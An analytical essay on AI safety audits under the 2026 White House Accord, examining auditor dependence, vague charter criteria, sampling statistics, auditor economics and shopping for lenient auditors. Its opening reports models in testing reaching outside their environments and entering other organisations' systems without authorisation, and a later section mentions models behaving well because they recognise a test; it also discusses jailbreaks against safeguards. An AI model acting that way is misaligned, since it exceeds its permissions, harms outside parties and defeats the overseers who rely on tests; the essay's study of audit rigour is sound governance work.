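# Can auditors who depend on the audited party hold AI deployers to a published charter?

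## The parties to an audit and what it is meant to achieve

An audit is a systematic examination in which a qualified outsider compares an organisation's conduct with a stated standard and gives a conclusion. In artificial intelligence (AI), the organisation often sets the standard itself. AI companies and some of the organisations that use their systems publish documents promising to test for dangers, refuse certain uses, or hold a model back until its safeguards work. They increasingly invite outsiders to check whether they have kept these promises, but the audited organisation often chooses the outsider, pays them or decides what they may see. Public accounting, pollution control and factory inspection faced this problem long before AI companies did.

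### The White House Accord

In the United States, the idea received presidential backing on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House listed in December as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached outside their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

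The signatories agreed to four layers of control. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and set dates for these layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House statement.

| Layer | What each company undertakes | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
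| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Under contract by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and see that the company fixes what they find | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

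As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd. A company must have its auditor under contract a month before it has to produce even minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine, and the company writes those standards itself.

The wording of the companies' commitment also changed. In September they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The later wording omits "independent", and monitoring a model is a different job from checking a company's controls, though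 the drafter may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, as Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The text also sets no test of independence or qualifications for auditors, gives government no role in selecting them and doesn't require them to publish their reports. Avani Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the Accord.

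### Three parties with different needs

Every audit involves an audited party, an auditor, and the people who rely on the auditor's report. For AI, these people include customers, investors, insurers and policymakers. They cannot assess safety themselves, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. This is the central argument for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes how such audits should work at the companies with the most capable models.

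The people who rely on an audit report seldom pay for it. They are many and scattered, each would gain only a little from a better audit, and each benefits just as much if somebody else buys it. Only the audited company can give an auditor access to its records and systems, so the natural arrangement is for the company to hire the auditor without involving the readers. This does little harm while the company is keeping its promises, because a reassuring report is then also true. But when the company has broken a promise, its interests conflict with those of the readers, who wanted an audit for that very case.

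A company does have its own reasons to want an accurate audit. Its engineers want to hear of a faulty safeguard before a thief exploits it, its directors may know as little as its customers, and it wastes money if nobody believes the report. Brundage and colleagues expect developers who pass rigorous audits to win business with governments and regulated industries. That would require buyers to tell a rigorous audit from a lax one, which at present they mostly can't. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, described transparency about evaluations as "quite poor overall right now" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

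### Charters, developers and deployers

A charter is a published document that says how an organisation will build, use or limit its AI systems, and that outsiders can check its conduct against. Charters come in several kinds. A safety framework ties decisions about releasing and safeguarding a model to risk thresholds. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among its examples. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model should act and respond. A signed commitment is a pledge that several organisations make together. Examples include the Accord and the 2024 Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories pledged to support outside testing of their models.

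A developer trains an AI system and a deployer puts one to use. Anthropic does both, training Claude and offering it to the public, while a bank that buys a model to answer customers is only a deployer. This difference affects how far a charter reaches. The Accord refers to companies "training and deploying" the most advanced models, but the law firm Crowell & Moring observed that few organisations train such models while a great many deploy them, and that it is still open whether those deployers will adopt the Accord (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues leave pure deployers out of their proposal because, they argue, developers control the basic nature of a system. They add that an audit of a company further down the chain would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

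An auditor checks conduct against stated criteria and gives a conclusion, while an evaluator tests models or safeguards and reports the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, is an evaluator. If another firm used SecureBio's measurements to conclude that a developer had kept its promise to test for biological risks, that firm would be the auditor. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" does not distinguish between the two roles, so a company might satisfy the clause with an outsider who tests its safeguards thoroughly but never states whether the company kept its promises.

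### Independence and the forms of dependence

Accountants' professional codes distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if outside pressure does not affect its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed observer would see no reason to doubt that judgement. Either can exist without the other. An auditor with a family connection to the audited party may still judge honestly, and one whose disclosures show no conflict may be hoping for a job there. Rules on independence mostly regulate appearance because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind.

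Whether an AI evaluator appears independent depends on who is judging. Eastland reported that Trump administration officials distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters favour slower AI development. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that many of the same organisations are too close to the AI industry and its money.

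Dependence is any reliance of the auditor on the audited party's goodwill, and it takes four main forms.

Fees are the most familiar source of dependence. An assessor may come to depend on regular contracts from a single AI company, a risk that Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider acute because many assessors are small. Banning payment that varies with the findings removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but the assessor still has a reason to please it in the hope of being hired again.

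Other business with a client can matter more to an auditor than the audit. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, staff from the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic as evaluators, and Anthropic is paying for this for the time being. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, under which evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial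 business with them. The Accenture arrangement appears not to meet that condition, unless the other business is too small to count as significant.

Access to a company's models can make an auditor dependent on the company even without a fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, takes no payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. An evaluator without early access has much less to evaluate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

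Shared funders and personal ties are the hardest form of dependence to identify. METR rents space in a research centre that also houses staff of AI companies, and has disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Bak-Coleman gives an invented example. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, hands her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, whom the pair had courted as an investor, funds the organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating his sister's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, has loopholes for such conflicts of interest: its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

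Part of this may be unavoidable for now, because the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule against auditors who have worked in the industry would exclude most of the people able to do the work.

### Two ways an audit turns into a performance

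Dependence on a client can bias an audit in the client's favour. The auditor rarely has to lie for this to happen. It can accept a narrow scope, settle for the tests that the client suggests, give the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result, or soften a sentence in the summary. Desai describes a firm that tests what it agreed to test and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

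The pull can operate even when no individual auditor is biased. Suppose five honest firms would examine the same doubtful safeguard, and three would fail it and two would pass it. A company that can guess their leanings hires one of the two that would pass it, and the public sees a pass. If the safeguard does breach the charter, that is a false pass, meaning a report of compliance where there was a breach. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

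An audit can also end up being done for show. The British accounting scholar Michael Power gave the classic account of this in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life, where he called audits "rituals of verification". Auditors can seldom inspect what people worry about, such as the quality of teaching or medical care, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the records that such an inspection needs. Sometimes the records stop reflecting the work, or people change the work to suit the records. In both cases the audit reassures people whether or not anything has improved.

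Power's argument applies even to honest, independent auditors, so changing who pays them would not answer it. Dependence plausibly makes the problem worse, because a client who wants a certificate and an auditor who wants to be rehired next year can both be content with a procedure that is visible, orderly and unlikely to find anything. The Accord's third layer is open to Power's criticism because the outsider's task is to assess whether the controls operate as intended. A monitoring system can do exactly what its designers intended while a model escapes by a route they never thought of. Brundage and colleagues also warn of a "checkbox exercise", but they attribute it to standards that are poor or that fall behind the technology.

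### What it takes to hold a deployer to a charter

An honest auditor is only part of what is needed. For an audit to hold a deployer to its charter, five conditions have to be met together:

1. The charter contains a promise that somebody could find broken. "We will deploy responsibly" does not qualify. A promise not to release a model above a stated level of risk without a named safeguard does.
2. The auditor gets enough evidence to tell. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Time is evidence as well: SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, where AEF-1 suggests that at least 20 are often necessary.
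3. The auditor is free to reach an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that the company broke its charter or that a safeguard does not work. The AI Evaluator Forum letter accordingly includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive an unwelcome result.
4. The report reaches the people who rely on it. Under the Accord it goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the public may have to take the company's word for the contents. OpenAI, which has engaged four outside assessors partly to meet its Accord commitments, has promised public reports, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
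5. Something happens after a breach. The board committee is supposed to see that the company fixes problems, but the Accord attaches no cost to leaving them unfixed.

Dependence can weaken an audit at any of these points, even before the audit begins, because the audited party also writes the charter. The following sections discuss the five conditions in turn, beginning with the wording of the promise.

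## How the promises in a charter become tests

OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from its most capable models, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company has tightened the meaning of that phrase. Suppose an auditor finds that the safeguards on one of these models stop most attempts to get help with a weapon but miss a few. The auditor could honestly report that OpenAI had kept its promise, or that it hadn't, because the phrase alone doesn't specify how many misses are too many. An auditor who wants the contract renewed can pick the interpretation the client prefers, and nobody could later show that the report was false.

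In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough to control the risk. When the framework is vaguely worded, a compliance review also becomes an adequacy review, because the auditor has to decide how much safety is enough before deciding whether the company delivered it.

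### Acts, measurements and judgements

Some clauses promise an act that either happened or did not. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes the clause "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is the company's own account of how dangerous its models are and what it does about the danger. An auditor can check the clause by looking at publication dates, which leaves a friendly auditor little room to be lenient. But a company can satisfy the clause with a badly reasoned report if it publishes on time.

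Other clauses promise a result that someone has to measure. Under the same policy, Anthropic plans to develop its internal red-teaming, meaning attacks on its own safeguards, until it "performs better at finding potential jailbreaks" than its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. To check this clause, someone has to collect the attacks from both groups and compare them.

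The phrase "sufficiently minimize" calls for a judgement. It comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly leave out the level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". Companies don't always use this latitude in their own favour. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before from test results and expert opinion.

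Judgements are even harder to audit when they depend on what other companies do. Homewood and colleagues point out that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have deployed. An auditor with full access to OpenAI would still know little about Meta's safeguards.

Checking different kinds of clause also takes different skills. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. Checking a measurement clause requires someone who can run attacks, while checking a judgement clause requires someone who can weigh a long argument based mostly on facts from the company.

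Anthropic has promised a third-party review of its compliance roughly once a year, but that review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The public could conclude from a clean result that Anthropic had published its reports and briefed the right people, but not that the safeguards work.

### Working through the red-teaming clause

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to turn a framework into checks. A reviewer can apply the text as written, turn it into a list of controls and check that each is in place, or turn it into a list of processes and grade how mature each one is. Under their "minimalist" option, the reviewer applies the text as written and looks only at how the company says it governs itself, and the public learns only that a review took place. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an independent review even if the review had tested almost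 nothing.

Anthropic's red-teaming clause is a good candidate for a control because it recently took effect. The company listed it among its plans for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had reached this threshold. Anthropic had already declared a similar goal complete, on its own assessment, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

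An auditor would start with the criterion, which differs between the two documents. Under the policy, internal red-teaming has to perform better than the bounty participants at attacking Anthropic's "deployment safeguards". Under the roadmap goal, it only had to match them, and only at attacking the classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also planned to judge whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", so the comparison would still depend on its own judgement. A firmer criterion would be the number of distinct jailbreaks each group finds that extract full answers to a fixed list of dangerous questions neither group has seen.

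The auditor needs every bounty submission, including those Anthropic rejected, along with the internal system's logs and a record of which safeguards each group attacked. The bounty hunters and the internal system have to attack the same version of the safeguards. The internal system's task is harder if Anthropic has already patched the holes the bounty hunters found, and easier if its designers have already studied the submissions. The auditor should also rerun a random sample of the attacks instead of accepting the company's grades.

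A test also needs a stated period. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Those results don't cover a classifier the company changed in October. Judging by that description, they also don't cover chemical weapons, which were part of the goal.

The auditor next sets the threshold for a material breach, meaning a shortfall big enough to matter to somebody relying on the report. Suppose the bounty hunters found 40 working jailbreaks and the internal system found 38 of them. Few readers would care if the two it missed each unlocked a single harmless-looking answer. But if one of them unlocked answers to nearly every dangerous question, the internal system missed the most important hole in the safeguards, and a reader couldn't tell that from the score of 38 out of 40. The auditor has to set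 the threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards someone can always make a respectable argument that the particular failure was minor.

Last, the auditor needs a decision rule for uncertain evidence. The research threshold itself shows how much depends on this. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Whether that counts as doubling depends on the rule:

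- If the best estimate decides, the pace has not doubled, because 1.9 is below 2.
- If the company must assume a doubling until the data exclude one, it has crossed this part of the threshold, because 2 lies inside the interval.
- If the data must exclude anything less than a doubling, it has not crossed, because the interval starts at 1.5.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which rule applies, and well-informed people have read the evidence differently. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97, Zinner reported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations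 leaned towards "not crossed" for that date. Alongside the review, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and wrote that much of the redacted evidence it had seen had several plausible interpretations. After reading that assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because people could disagree about this evidence without any motive to do so, an auditor who had a motive could have defended either answer.

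Anthropic's November announcement raises another problem of interpretation. Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models, and a day earlier had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that "crosses the threshold". One could argue that this requirement applies now, or that it won't apply until Anthropic names a model. The policy leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, can also require a public or private review, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR review part of the August report before declaring the threshold met, so it may well keep inviting reviewers under either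 reading.

### What accountants ask of a criterion

Accountants who check things other than financial statements, such as a company's reported emissions, have a standard, ISAE 3000, for deciding whether a promise is fit to audit. The standard, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria.

A criterion is relevant if it produces information that helps the report's readers make decisions, and complete if it leaves out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. It is reliable if different practitioners using it would measure the same thing consistently, neutral if it is free from bias, and understandable if the readers can follow it.

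The phrase "sufficiently minimize" isn't a reliable criterion unless someone defines "sufficiently", because two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and disagree. Anthropic's promise to publish reports is a reliable criterion but far from a complete one, because an auditor can't judge a report's quality from its date. Neutrality is a problem for every charter, because the company wrote the criteria an auditor will use to judge it. The standard doesn't forbid this, but the accountant must still consider whether the criteria bias the result. An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable and can't get them changed must decline the engagement, unless a law requires it. AI evaluators have no equivalent rule, and an evaluator that refused to assess a vague clause would give up access and perhaps a fee.

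The profession also distinguishes three kinds of engagement, which readers can easily mistake for one another.

| Engagement | What the accountant does | What the report contains | The red-teaming clause as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out specific checks agreed in advance with the client | Findings of fact, with no conclusion | "We reran 50 of the internal jailbreaks and 46 worked" |
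| Limited assurance | Makes enquiries and does a restricted amount of testing | A statement that nothing found suggests the claim is materially wrong | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the bounty hunters did better" |
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | An opinion that the claim is correct in all material respects | "In our opinion, internal red-teaming outperformed the bounty hunters" |

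Even reasonable assurance requires judgement, because the accountant must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level". But professional standards, and in some countries inspectors, constrain that judgement. In agreed-upon procedures, the client and the accountant choose the checks together, and the international standard for this work doesn't require the accountant to be independent. Such work can be respectable, but it becomes misleading when a company presents the findings as a verdict on its charter.

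Brundage and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI. At the lowest of their four levels, which they call limited assurance, an auditor spends perhaps a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on the company's statements. The auditor might notice that a written policy conflicts with the supporting documents, but couldn't tell whether staff do what the documents describe, and so couldn't tell whether the company keeps its charter in practice. An auditor at the next level up reproduces some of the company's tests, interviews staff and checks that the tested model is the one in use. An audit would have to reach this level to confirm that the company had followed its own release rule. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more.

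### What a run of clean tests proves

An auditor can test promises about a model's behavior only on a sample of the conversations the model might have. Suppose a developer promises that its model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, and an auditor runs n independent tests. If the model breaks the promise in a share p of conversations like those tested, the chance that the auditor finds no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ.

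The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 tests without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is 1%. A model that breached at that rate would do so 10,000 times in a million conversations. The real rate might be much lower, or zero, but 300 tests aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one breach in a million conversations would take about three million clean tests.

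An auditor can therefore easily favour a client by running fewer tests. A model with a 1% breach rate has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a breach, but about a 60% chance of passing 50. If the company can repeat the 50-test audit three times and publish the best result, its chance of a clean report rises to about 94%, with no change to the model. An auditor can prevent this by publishing the number of tests beforehand and reporting every run.

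This assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they usually don't. Three hundred rewordings of the same 30 requests may carry little more information than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. Tests also miss some types of real conversation. Suppose 2% of real conversations are very long, the model breaks its promise in a quarter of those, and the auditor tests only short ones. The auditor could keep testing indefinitely without finding a breach, even though users would encounter breaches in 5,000 of every million conversations.

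Attackers widen the gap because they choose their requests and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A system with a breach rate that sounds small for ordinary users therefore offers almost no protection against a patient attacker.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't show the auditor how it behaves in deployment.

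So the 3/n bound is a best case. A report of "no breaches in 300 tests" supports a claim about the charter's promise only if it also describes how the auditor chose the tests and how they differ from ordinary use.

### When the audited party rewrites the charter

Even a precise promise binds a company only until the company changes it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a risk under its framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said the framework covers severe harms that meet a specific definition, and that persuasion didn't meet it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. Whoever is right, an auditor checking OpenAI against the new framework would have no promise about persuasion to test.

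Anthropic made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. It had also committed to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

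That may be the right strategy, but it turns the strictest requirements into recommendations, which nobody can breach, so an auditor cannot test compliance with them. Anthropic did keep some firm promises that depend on its rivals. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such a scenario applies, and an auditor would have the same difficulty.

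*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a qualified defence of the rewrite, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise that can't be kept invites either a breach or an auditor willing to overlook one, but if companies withdraw every promise that becomes hard to keep, auditors will have only the easy ones left to test.

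Some revisions make a charter easier to audit. Readers noticed in early 2026 that Anthropic's research threshold could refer to doubling the pace of AI progress or to doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace. It later gave an example in which computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year. Doubling the pace would then bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), because two years of normal progress would happen in one. In July it specified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The July revision made the criterion clearer and narrower, and took effect a week before the date at which Anthropic's August report assessed its models.

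A company can also revise a commitment right after missing it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was minor and the company volunteered the information, but a company that had missed something serious could revise its commitment in the same way.

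An auditor can deal with many of the problems caused by changes to a charter by testing each act against the version in force that day, listing every change during the period, and reporting whether the conduct would have broken the previous version. Anthropic keeps old versions online with a log of changes, which makes this comparison possible. But it promises to publish a new version only "prior to or on its effective date", so the company could drop a requirement on the day it would otherwise have broken it. Laws that bind developers to their published frameworks don't stop them from changing those frameworks. A fixed notice period of, say, 60 days would at least give an auditor time to report on the old promise before the company replaced it.

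## How fees and repeat business affect an auditor's verdict

An auditor who finds a breach can report it and risk losing the client, or pass the company and risk disgrace if someone else discovers the breach later. How tempting it is to pass the company depends on four quantities.

Let V be the present value of the auditor's expected future profit from the client, and q the added chance of losing the client after an adverse finding. Reporting an adverse finding honestly then costs the auditor qV on average. Let L be everything the auditor would lose if a false pass came to light, including lawsuits, fines and other clients, and p the chance that it does. A false pass costs pL on average. An auditor who cares only about money will therefore report honestly when pL is greater than qV.

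Suppose an audit earns $2 million of profit a year, starting next year, and the auditor values profit a year away at 0.9 of profit today. With these illustrative numbers, the present value of the work is V = 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 9 = $18 million. If an adverse finding adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, reporting it has an expected cost of $9 million. If being exposed for hiding the finding would cost the auditor $100 million, honest reporting is more profitable only when the chance of exposure exceeds 9%.

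Suppose the auditor also earns $10 million a year from other work for the same client, and that a displeased client would take all its business elsewhere. V rises to $108 million, honesty costs the auditor $54 million, and the chance of exposure has to exceed 54%, even though the audit and its fee haven't changed. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's products is an example of such other work.

If the client can't dismiss the auditor and buys nothing else from it, q is zero. The auditor then loses no money by reporting honestly, so any chance of exposure is enough to deter a false verdict.

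| Auditor's situation | V | q | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | $18m | 0.5 | $100m | 9% |
| Audit plus $10m a year from other work | $108m | 0.5 | $100m | 54% |
| Audit only, at a small firm with $20m to lose | $18m | 0.5 | $20m | 45% |
| No possible dismissal, no other work | $18m | 0 | $100m | 0% |

The table includes a small firm because an auditor can't lose more than it has, and many AI evaluators are small. Delay also weakens the threat of exposure. If exposure would come five years later, a loss of $100 million is worth about $59 million today, which raises the 9% in the top row to 15%. Doubt about whether there was a breach weakens the threat too. An auditor who thinks there is a 50% chance of a breach expects a pass to cost half as much, which raises the 9% to 18%.

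For AI audits, p may be very low, because somebody has to notice the breach and then show that the auditor should have caught it. Nobody can show that for a clause as vague as "sufficiently minimize", and a determined attacker may never test a weak safeguard while the AI model is on sale. Most auditors also dislike lying, which the table doesn't account for. Counting that dislike as an extra loss from a false pass would lower every threshold.

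### Auditors with many clients

Profits from other clients can make up much of L. An auditor that already knows a company's books can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer, so it expects to profit from every client it keeps. These profits tempt it to please each client. But as the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), the auditor stands to lose the profits from all its other clients if they learn that it cheated for one. Larger firms have more to lose and should therefore be more independent.

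Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth V, and exposure would drive away half of the others. Then L is ½(n − 1)V. If q is also one half, an adverse finding costs ½V, and honesty pays when p exceeds 1/(n − 1). V cancels out, so the size of the fees doesn't matter as long as the clients are equally valuable. The break-even chance of exposure is 1% for a firm with 101 clients and 20% for a firm with six. With two clients, honesty doesn't pay even if exposure is certain.

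Firms that audit company accounts are usually at the safe end of this range. Reynolds and Francis (2000) found in *Does Size Matter?*, using 1996 data, that the largest client of each Big Five accounting firm had less than 0.2% of the combined sales of all the companies the firm audited. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a specialist in auditing frontier developers is unlikely to have more than six clients. DeAngelo's argument applies better to a general accounting or consulting firm with thousands of clients outside AI, provided those clients would care about a botched AI audit. But such a firm also has the most other services to sell to an AI company.

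Even a large audit firm can depend on a single client at the local office that decides the verdict. Reynolds and Francis calculated that the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales its local office audited, and losing a large client could mean job cuts and lower pay for the partners there. A scandal, however, hurts every office. Arthur Andersen had an enormous bond in DeAngelo's sense and lost all of it after Enron. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe how the firm's ethics watchdogs had lost influence to its salesmen over the years.

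DeAngelo's argument also requires the other clients to want an honest auditor. Since 2002, US law has made the auditors of larger public companies disclose serious weaknesses in the internal controls that keep the accounts accurate, which is close to what the Accord's outside auditor is supposed to do for safety controls. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, found that for each additional adverse opinion of this kind, an audit office had 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees over the next year. They excluded clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion, so the slower growth came from companies the auditor hadn't criticised. The published version (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) adds that offices recovered some of the growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions. Honesty towards one client therefore costs the auditor more than the model's qV, because it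 also puts off others.

Some evidence suggests instead that companies want good auditors. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, asked 17 members of audit committees, the directors who supervise a company's audit, to choose between pairs of audit teams. A record of accurate opinions explained more of their choices than most other common signs of quality. Mert Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that companies prefer auditors who do well in inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The survey was small, but the inspection result is based on actual choices. It is also compatible with Cowle and Rowe's result, because a company can want a competent auditor and still avoid one known for publishing bad news. An AI company that wanted the best evaluator would have no comparable inspection record to consult.

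### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Shopping for a lenient auditor works even when every auditor is honest, and works better the more auditors a company can approach. If 60% of auditors would fail a doubtful safeguard, a company that hires one at random gets a pass 40% of the time. If it can privately consult three who judge independently and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 78%, and with five, to 92%. A reader can't interpret the published pass without knowing how many auditors the company approached.

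Before the financial crisis of 2008, the bankers who designed collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) could easily shop for a favourable rating. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The safest tranches are first in line for payment, and credit rating agencies usually graded them AAA, the highest rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the bankers had free use of the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. If they couldn't agree with an agency, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and try a competitor. An AI company that knows which tests each evaluator runs could predict results in much the same way.

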